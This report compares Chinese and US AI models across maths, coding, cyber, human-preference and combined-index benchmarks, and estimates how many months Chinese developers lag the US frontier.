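Epoch AI's FrontierMath is much harder. Mathematicians wrote its problems specially for it, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version, which has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. A model can reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens, then must submit a short program that returns the answer. A computer checks only the answer, not the reasoning. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems because they contained errors, so scores from before and after then are not comparable.

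Epoch AI keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reproduces its results on them, including these:

| Model | Country | Date of test (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | US | 29 September | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 30 August | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 22 September | 95.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | 13 October | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | China | 4 August | 46.3% |
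| Kimi K3 | China | 17 July | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, September version | China | 2 September | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 25 August | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025 | US | 12 June | 19.5% |

The best Chinese model solved 19 of the 41 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40. Astra ran at a medium reasoning setting, while Qwen3.8 Max and K3 ran at very high ones. With so few problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 8 points. The drop between the two versions of Qwen3.8 Max could therefore be chance, but the gap between either version and GPT-6 Astra could not.

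K3's lag was longer here than on most tests. As scaling01 pointed out, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old when K3 came out. K3 scored twice as high as GPT-5 Pro, which was nine months old. Its lag in research mathematics was therefore between seven and nine months, compared with scaling01's estimate of four to five months across many skills.

Qwen3.8 Max may have been closer. LLM Reference also lists an April 2026 score of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old version of the test, or 19 of its 48 private problems, but does not record who ran it. If all 19 answers still counted after the revision, GPT-5.5 Pro would have 19 out of 41, the same score as Qwen3.8 Max, and the corrections might have raised its score further. By this rough estimate, Alibaba was at least three months behind in early August.

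OpenAI's best score then rose from about 40% in April to 98% at the end of August, when no Chinese model had reached 50%. US models have now solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems, but the test can still measure the progress of Chinese models. The date a Chinese model first passes 90% will show how long China took to match GPT-6 Astra on this test. LLM Reference's list of 25 models does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4 Max, which are newer than the Chinese models above.

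OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which might inflate its models' scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, a post by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. However, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Anthropic doesn't have this access, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%. The access therefore can't explain a 50-point gap between US and Chinese models.

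### Repairing programs and rewriting them

CAISI has two software tests, and V4 Pro looks much weaker on one than on the other. SWE-bench Verified has 489 real problems from 12 popular open-source projects, such as the web framework Django. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that the relevant tests pass. In PortBench, the model gets a working command-line tool and must recreate it in another programming language. The model's score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.

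The scores below come from CAISI's evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

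V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (74% to 81%) and by 34 points on the private PortBench. A difference in difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the wider gap. Because a gap in points depends on how hard the test is, odds of success are a better comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro's odds are 2.8 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 4.3 to 1, or about 1.5 times as high. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.5 times V4 Pro's, though the comparison is approximate because PortBench gives credit for partly working programs. If PortBench were just a harder version of the same test, the ratio should have stayed roughly the same.

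The difference could be due to contamination, if DeepSeek trained on the public problems. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, has nearly the same two scores as V4 Pro, so V4 Pro's drop doesn't suggest a problem specific to Chinese developers. Contamination could still affect all developers, and OpenAI certainly knows SWE-bench Verified, because it developed the test. The Claude models also suggest that public scores can rise without much wider progress. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 1 on PortBench.

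The result also depends on which US model V4 Pro is compared with. GPT-5.5 is unusually good at PortBench, where it leads Opus 4.8 by 17 points despite trailing it on the public test. Against Opus 4.6, V4 Pro's disadvantage in odds grows only from a factor of 1.3 on the public test to 1.9 on PortBench. V4 Pro's PortBench score has a margin of error of 5 points, so this increase could be due to chance.

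The type of work probably explains most of what remains. Any model has been trained on a lot of Django's code and the discussion around it, whether or not its training data included the test's answers. It can often fix a reported problem by changing a few lines, but to port a tool it has to reproduce all of the tool's behaviour, and mistakes accumulate. CAISI allowed twice as many tokens per task for PortBench as for SWE-bench Verified.

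DeepSeek's own results show a similar split. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that V4.1 Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ProgramBench, which scaling01 rates highly for its scope and longer tasks, V4.1 Flash scored 20.3% and Opus 5 scored 37.0%. The ProgramBench gap is more convincing than the near-tie on DeepSWE because a developer has no reason to exaggerate how far its model trails a competitor's.

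Chinese models have nevertheless improved quickly at routine repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 25% for DeepSeek R1, 56% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 75% for GLM-5.2, which came out 17 months after R1. GLM-5.2 still scored below Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. Small differences between testers' results mean little, however, because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that the same updated version of V4 Pro scored 55% in tests by the company Vals AI and 79% in tests by Artificial Analysis, which used a different scaffold.

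### Web pages and GPU kernels

Kimi K3 led all US models in web design when it came out. In Code Arena: Frontend, people choose between web pages made by different models, and the site converts their choices into ratings like those of chess players. K3's rating was 1,679, compared with 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. On the usual chess scale, a 48-point lead means K3 would win about 57% of its comparisons with Fable 5. That is a real lead, but people who judge a page by how it looks and works may not notice poor code behind it.

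K3 was also at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests how well models write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on an accelerator. A faster kernel lets the same chip do more work. Scaling01 puts K3 level with Fable 5, which was 37 days older, so any lag was about a month at most. Kernel speed is easy to measure automatically, so kernel writing is well suited to reinforcement learning.

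Kernel writing matters for the chip gap because companies with few chips gain a lot from faster software. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that, according to Moonshot, K3 wrote a compiler, MiniTriton, that matches or beats the widely used Triton on some workloads. MiniTriton produces code for Nvidia chips. The same skill could be even more useful for Huawei's chips, whose software needs more work. But Huawei's chips have a different design, and models have had far fewer examples to learn from.

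Chinese developers now more widely claim to lead in coding. Alibaba said in November that Qwen4 Max had outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba has not released the model's weights, so CAISI can't run it on its own servers as it did with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### Long tasks and cyberattacks

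The research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In software, this horizon doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. One can therefore turn a ratio of horizons into a lag:

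lag = 4 months × log₂(US horizon ÷ Chinese horizon)

If horizons double every four months, a Chinese model with a quarter of the best US model's horizon would be eight months behind. But METR has tested mostly US models, so hacking tests are better evidence of how Chinese models handle long tasks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These estimates are for open-weight models from any country, but GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are both Chinese.

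According to Clark, the institute used 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4 Pro fell between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in hacking, but comparable overall to the older GPT-5.2. Z.ai was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

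The lag was longer when a model had to combine many skills. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier.

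Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well short of the US frontier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
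| ExploitBench, tasks that ended in full control of the program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

A model with a time horizon of 20 hours would complete about half of all tasks of that length. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so its horizon for this kind of work is probably well under 20 hours, while that of the best US models is probably somewhat longer. But this is only one task, and no defenders were trying to stop the attack.

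Partial credit on ExploitBench can hide a gap between models. In each task, the model has to build an attack around a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it scores points for each stage it reaches. K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code, while the strongest US models reached it in about half of the tasks. K3 still scored 32%, not far below the 38% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8 or the 41% for GPT-5.5.

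DeepSeek says it has caught up on another test, CyberGym. In its own table, V4.1 Flash scored 88.1%, higher than any rival's listed score. K3's results are a reason to wait for independent tests with long attacks before concluding that the lag in hacking has disappeared.

### LongCat-2.0, trained on Chinese chips

DeepSeek V4 Pro makes the best comparison for LongCat-2.0, because the two models are almost the same size. DeepSeek released V4 Pro two months earlier and probably pre-trained it on Nvidia chips. The table combines Meituan's scores, as reported in The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, with DeepSeek's own:

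| Test | LongCat-2.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repair in several programming languages) | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.9% | 90.1% |

LongCat-2.0 was slightly ahead in coding, clearly behind in mathematics and about level in science. The companies used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the chips. But there is no sign in it that training on Chinese chips makes a model worse for a given amount of computation. This is to be expected, since a chip that calculates correctly should produce much the same model as any other. Slower chips mainly limit how much training a company can do and how many experiments it can run first.

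LongCat-2.0 again appears strongest in coding relative to US models. In Meituan's results, it beats GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both software tests but trails Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It trails GPT-5.5 and Gemini on the mathematics and science tests and in following instructions. The mathematics comparison is uncertain, however, because DeepSeek had measured 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on IMO-AnswerBench, slightly below the score Meituan gives LongCat-2.0.

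Third-party evidence is much scarcer. LongCat-2.0's weights are public, but the model does not appear in CAISI's tables, UK AISI's comparison of open models or the FrontierMath results above.

CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier. If LongCat-2.0, which came out two months later, is about as capable, it was about ten months behind at release and would score about 44% on PortBench. This is a guess based on the two models' similar size and developer-reported scores, and one run of CAISI's tests on LongCat-2.0 would be better evidence.

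### What short, checkable tasks leave out

Most of these tests use tasks that a computer can mark, so testers can run them cheaply on many models. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and a SWE-bench problem comes with software tests that check whether the repair works. Mathematicians and programmers also do work that these tasks don't cover. A mathematician has to choose which problem to study and convince others of the proof, and a programmer often has to find out what the customer wants and write code that other people can maintain.

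Tests of longer professional work give conflicting results. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tests models on the work of tax professionals in *DAYJOB*. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. The best Chinese model, Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, and Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max passed none. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed only 3.2%, closer to Hy4 Preview than to any of the leading Claude models.

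K3 did far better on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work through thousands of files to produce documents such as spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis gave it a rating of 1,543, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. On the Elo scale used in chess, K3 would win about 46% of comparisons with Fable 5. K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

The different subjects and scoring methods may each explain part of this. In a rating based on comparisons, a model gets credit for work that is nearly as good as a rival's. Under a strict pass mark, a tax return with one serious mistake gets no credit, so a model that usually makes one will score close to zero even if the rest of its work is excellent. The comparison rating is more useful to someone who has to correct the output anyway, and the pass mark to someone who wants to use it unchecked.

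## Language generation judged by people and by other models

A poem or a letter of condolence can succeed in many ways, so it can't be marked right or wrong like a FrontierMath answer. Older translation tests counted how many words and phrases a program's version shared with a human translation, which penalised good translations that used different words. Evaluators now often compare models at writing and conversation by showing two answers to a person or another language model and asking which is better.

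### From votes to ratings

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one (Contrary Research). Arena's text ranking had 9.2 million votes by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength. If A is twice as strong as B, A should win two comparisons for every one that B wins. On the chess-style scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength, so the chance that A wins, leaving out ties, is:

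1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the November ranking with 1,527 points, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 1,481. MiMo's score minus Gemini's is −46, and 10^(−46 ÷ 400) is about 0.77. Gemini should therefore win 1 ÷ (1 + 0.77), or about 57%, of its comparisons with MiMo.

Only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any expected result, so expressing a lead as a percentage of a rating makes no sense. Stanford University's AI Index did this in 2025, when it reported that the best US model's lead over the best Chinese model on this leaderboard had shrunk from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. At ratings near 1,400, a 1.7% lead is about 24 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

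### The text leaderboard in November 2026

No Chinese model was in the top 15 on 22 November, either overall or in Arena's separate ranking for creative writing. The best Chinese model therefore had at most the score of the model in 15th place, and at least MiMo's score:

| Ranking | Best US model | Best Chinese model | US lead | Expected US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | 1,481 to 1,493 | 34 to 46 points | 55–57% |
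| Creative writing | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,525 | 1,451 to 1,482 | 43 to 74 points | 56–60% |

These leads are probably too large to be due to chance. In June, Arena gave Moonshot's highest-ranked model a score of 1,462 ± 5, based on about 22,600 votes, and Moonshot's other five models had margins of error of 3 to 7 points. Newer models have fewer votes and wider margins of error. Creative writing gets about a sixth of all votes, so its margins of error should be roughly two and a half times as wide.

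Chinese models were closer to the leading US models in July. Kimi K3 tied GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reported that K3 ranked in the top ten for text and first for web design. Google, Anthropic and Meta have since added several stronger models.

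The US lead in Arena's November votes was wider than the 24 points of early 2025. This doesn't support the claim in Stanford's 2026 index, cited in State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, that the performance gap between the two countries has effectively closed. But Arena has changed its method since early 2025, and some strong Chinese models may be missing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records Kimi K3.1 Pro joining the agent and web-design rankings in October, but not the text ranking.

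The changelog also has no entry for LongCat-2.0 or Huawei's openPangu models between late April and late October. It is incomplete, since it also omits K3's arrival in the text ranking. Still, this section has no Arena score for a large model known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Meituan's older LongCat-Flash-Chat ranked 172nd in November, and an experimental version from February ranked 109th.

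OpenAI had no model in the text top 15 either. Arena added GPT-6 Astra in September, shortly after the model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranks 101st, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, which ranks 108th. Voters evidently reward something other than the ability to solve hard problems.

### Length, layout and familiarity

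Longer answers with headings, lists and bold type tend to win votes even when their content is no better. In 2024 Arena's researchers introduced "style control" to correct for this. They added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which estimates each feature's effect on votes and removes it from the ratings. Length had the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

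Two rankings for prompts in French suggest that style control lowers Chinese models' positions. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), published on 21 December 2025, Chinese companies had four of the top nine models without style control, and Baidu was first. Six days earlier, US companies had all of the top nine in LMArena's default ranking, which applies style control.

The number of votes grew by only about 1% between those dates, so new votes can't explain most of the change. Newly added models might explain part of it, because the list grew from 176 models to 178 and Baidu's model had only 179 votes. With a margin of error of 47 points, its true rank could have been anywhere from first to 38th. A ranking for one language needs thousands of votes per model to measure a gap of 40 points.

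Arena found two more biases in 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both, as it does for length. The second bias is probably a preference for continuity, which has little to do with answer quality.

A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful information. These corrections can penalize it anyway, because the calculation can't fully separate length from information.

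### Testing many versions in private

Companies can enter unreleased models in Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They argued that a company inflates its rating when it tests many versions and publishes only the best score.

Some of that inflation is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each has a margin of error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 10 points too high. New votes after the release should remove this error, provided the company releases the same version. Meta didn't do that with Llama 4. The version that ranked second in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The model people could download ranked far lower, and was 260th in November 2026.

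Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Companies can use this data to train models for the prompts Arena's users write and the answers they prefer. Such an imbalance would hurt Chinese developers, because most of their leading models have been open-weight. Arena disputed some of the study's figures and replied that any developer could test models before release. A company that can afford to train and submit more versions still has an advantage, though OpenAI's current position shows that access to data doesn't guarantee a high rank.

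### Facts and politics

A voter who asks a model about a medicine or a tax rule often can't tell whether a confident answer is correct. In response, Surge AI built Antidote, a leaderboard for which doctors, lawyers and engineers read every answer in full. Expert grading costs much more per answer than public voting. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that quick votes are unreliable.

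China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many Chinese models refuse questions about political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or answer with the government's position. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models it tested.

The effect on an overall rating is probably small. Suppose 1% of prompts concern such subjects and a Chinese model loses every vote on them. If it wins half of the other comparisons, its overall win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, which lowers its rating by 3 to 4 points. The restrictions matter far more to a historian or journalist than this small change in the average would imply.

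### When a model is the judge

Human votes are slow to collect, so many evaluators have a language model choose the better answer instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

The same study found serious biases in the models' judgments. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and Anthropic's first Claude model in 24%. Evaluators can reduce this bias by running every comparison in both orders. When the researchers padded an answer by repeating its list items in different words, GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

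GPT-4 also appeared to favour its own answers, giving itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, although the researchers had too little data to be sure. For comparison, a rise in win rate from 50% to 60% is worth 70 rating points, more than the US lead in Arena's overall ranking. Later judge models may be less biased, but a test that uses an American judge to compare Chinese and American models should at least repeat the comparison with a Chinese judge. This wouldn't remove all the bias, because some developers train their models on a rival's outputs, and a judge trained this way may favour the rival's model for its familiar style.

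### Tests in Chinese

Chinese evaluators have used both human and model judges. SuperCLUE comes from the group behind CLUE, a set of Chinese language tests. Its first version combined anonymous user votes, open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, and multiple-choice versions of the same questions (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *SuperCLUE*). Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions alone was a poor predictor of which open-ended answers people preferred. GPT-4 ranked first, ahead of all the Chinese models, although it also judged the open-ended answers.

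*Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, from HKU Business School at the University of Hong Kong, found that Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 did best in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a clear advantage in English. The report used both human and model judges and covered 14 models in Chinese and 16 in English, on tasks that included translation, role-playing and long conversations.

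HKU Business School's *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)* used a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as one of its judges. This model compared answers in pairs on four kinds of task, and the school converted the results into chess-style ratings. The judge was older and weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, so it may have been less able to recognise the better of two good answers. The school's overall average also included subject knowledge and "safety and responsibility", so it measured more than writing.

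Results depend on who votes as well as on the language. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's own site for side-by-side comparisons as aimed at a Chinese audience. Its results differed from those of the American site. People in China may ask about different things and have different expectations of a polite or well-written answer, and the site also included more Chinese models.

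These results make it plausible that Chinese models do relatively better in Chinese than in English, but GPT-4 Turbo and Ernie Bot 4 both date from 2023, so the results are too old to show how large the difference is today. A current estimate would need the same models, judges and kinds of prompt in both languages.

### Why the gap in votes looks small

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 looks smaller in Arena's votes than on CAISI's tests. In November V4 Pro had 1,458 points on Arena, against 1,496 for the standard version of Opus 4.6 and 1,503 at its high reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 should therefore win 55–56% of their comparisons, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. On CAISI's hacking, program-translation and abstract-puzzle tests, the odds that Opus 4.6 would succeed were 1.8 to 2 times V4 Pro's. The comparison is rough because winning a vote and solving a task are different events.

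Easy prompts probably explain much of this. Many visitors ask for something that both models do well, such as a short email, and then choose almost at random or by tone. Suppose this is true of 80% of prompts, and the better model wins 85% of votes on the other 20%. Its overall win rate is:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 85% = 57%

That equals Gemini's expected win rate against MiMo, so an overall lead of about 50 points could hide a 300-point lead on the prompts that separate the two models.

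The same ratings look very different when converted into months. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and still outranked every Chinese model in late November, which implies a backward-looking lag of more than nine months. The lag is long because the top scores have hardly moved. Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months after Opus 4.6, has almost the same rating. By this measure OpenAI would also be more than nine months behind, so the text ranking is a poor way to estimate how far Chinese developers trail in capability. It is better evidence of how a Chinese chatbot compares in everyday use, where most people would notice little difference.

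## Combined indices that turn scores into months

The best Chinese models' lag varies by test, from none in web design to about nine months in research mathematics. To get a single national figure, analysts combine many tests into one ability score per model, then find when the leading US models reached that score. CAISI and Epoch AI publish the most detailed results. Artificial Analysis and Bloomberg Intelligence publish simpler measures.

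### Ability and difficulty

A plain average of test scores works only if every model takes the same tests. Testers keep retiring easy benchmarks and adding harder ones, so a new model could have a lower average than an older and weaker one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids this problem by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

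CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ, it assumes:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by e, or about 2.7. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. We can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

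CAISI converts the abilities to a chess-style scale, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. The ratio of their odds on any one task is therefore:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

How much this matters depends on the task:

| GPT-5.5's chance of success | GPT-5.5's odds | V4 Pro's odds | V4 Pro's chance of success |
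|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | 39% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.07 to 1 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.11 to 1 | 0.008 to 1 | 0.8% |

The same difference in ability costs V4 Pro 11 percentage points on the easiest of these tasks and 51 on the next.

The gap in actual scores looks smaller than a factor of 14. On the hacking challenges, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. Much of the discrepancy arises because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has three tasks, and GPT-5.5's chances of solving them are 99%, 50% and 1%, for an average of 50%. If its odds are 14 times V4 Pro's on every task, V4 Pro's chances are 88%, 7% and nearly zero, for an average of 31%. The odds ratio between the two averages is only 2.2, because both models usually solve the easy task and fail the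 hard one, leaving only the middle task to separate them clearly.

### A slope for each benchmark

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works with scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single tasks. It therefore needs a second number for each benchmark, a slope, which measures how strongly the score responds to ability:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it. Suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other a slope of 0.4. A model with an ability of 145 would score 38% on the first and 12% on the second, while a model at 155 would score 62% and 88%. The same ten-point difference in ability produces a gap of 24 percentage points on the first benchmark and 76 on the second. A benchmark with tasks of very mixed difficulty tends to have a gentle slope, for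 the reason shown in the three-task example.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, as with Arena's ratings. The scores change when new results come in, because each one depends on all the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 154.6 in its September data.

### From ability to months

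A difference in ability scores can be converted into a lag in time using the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. One point therefore corresponds to about 26 days, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's two-point change to almost two months.

In September, Kimi K3 had an ECI of 157.3. The US trend line reached that level around 10 February 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so K3 was 5.1 months behind. Epoch AI's 90% range for K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which implies a lag of about three to seven months. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than that, because an error in the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty moves the scores of K3 and its US rivals in the same direction.

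CAISI also draws a straight line for each country through the models that set a national record. It starts with OpenAI's o1, when, in its view, frontier models began to reason. The shaded band around each line shows which other straight lines would fit the data acceptably.

Epoch AI used a different calculation for its average lag of seven months. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model available and counted the time since a US model first scored more than one point higher. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. A daily average includes the waits between releases, so it is usually longer than the lag on a release day.

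### The estimates compared

These are the main estimates of the overall lag:

| Estimate | Period or date | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and US models | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, daily average | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | ECI, daily average | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks | About 8 |
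| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks | About 6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |

CAISI and Epoch AI agree closely on V4 Pro. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, and on Epoch AI's index it scored 149.2 points to GPT-5's 150. GPT-5 came out 8.5 months before V4 Pro. The best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released four days before V4 Pro and scored 151.0 points, so its lag was more than a month shorter than V4 Pro's.

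CAISI and Epoch AI agree less well on GLM-5.2. CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, while Epoch AI's trend line puts it 8.6 months behind. One reason may be that CAISI changed its tests. Its evaluation of V4 Pro gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro did badly. The 15 benchmarks for GLM-5.2 include no abstract-reasoning test. So the fall in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six doesn't show that Chinese developers gained two months on the US between April and June.

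The four-month figure for open-weight models is best read as a lower estimate of the lag. It is close to an estimate for China, because the best open-weight models in that period were all Chinese. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and the open model needed to score higher in only 5% of those refits. This lenient rule therefore counts US models that the open model might have matched. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight ECI points, which at 14 points a year is about seven months. A report by the software organisation Mozilla also arrived at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

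CAISI's latest estimate of overall ability is for GLM-5.2. Its later assessment of K3, with UK AISI, covers only hacking and bases K3's ability score on one benchmark of 41 tasks. In Epoch AI's scores from 1 September, K3 was still the best Chinese model. Its level matches the US trend line in February, so the lag had grown to 6.7 months by 1 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4 Max and MiniMax M4 came later.

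### Why Kimi K3 has two very different lags

K3 was about five months behind on ECI and a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index when compared with neighbouring models. scaling01 attributes the difference to the second index's choice of tests. That index's weights are set by hand, and in July, agentic tasks and short coding problems, both of which K3 is good at, made up 58% of the total. ECI accounts for each test's difficulty and includes FrontierMath, where K3 did poorly.

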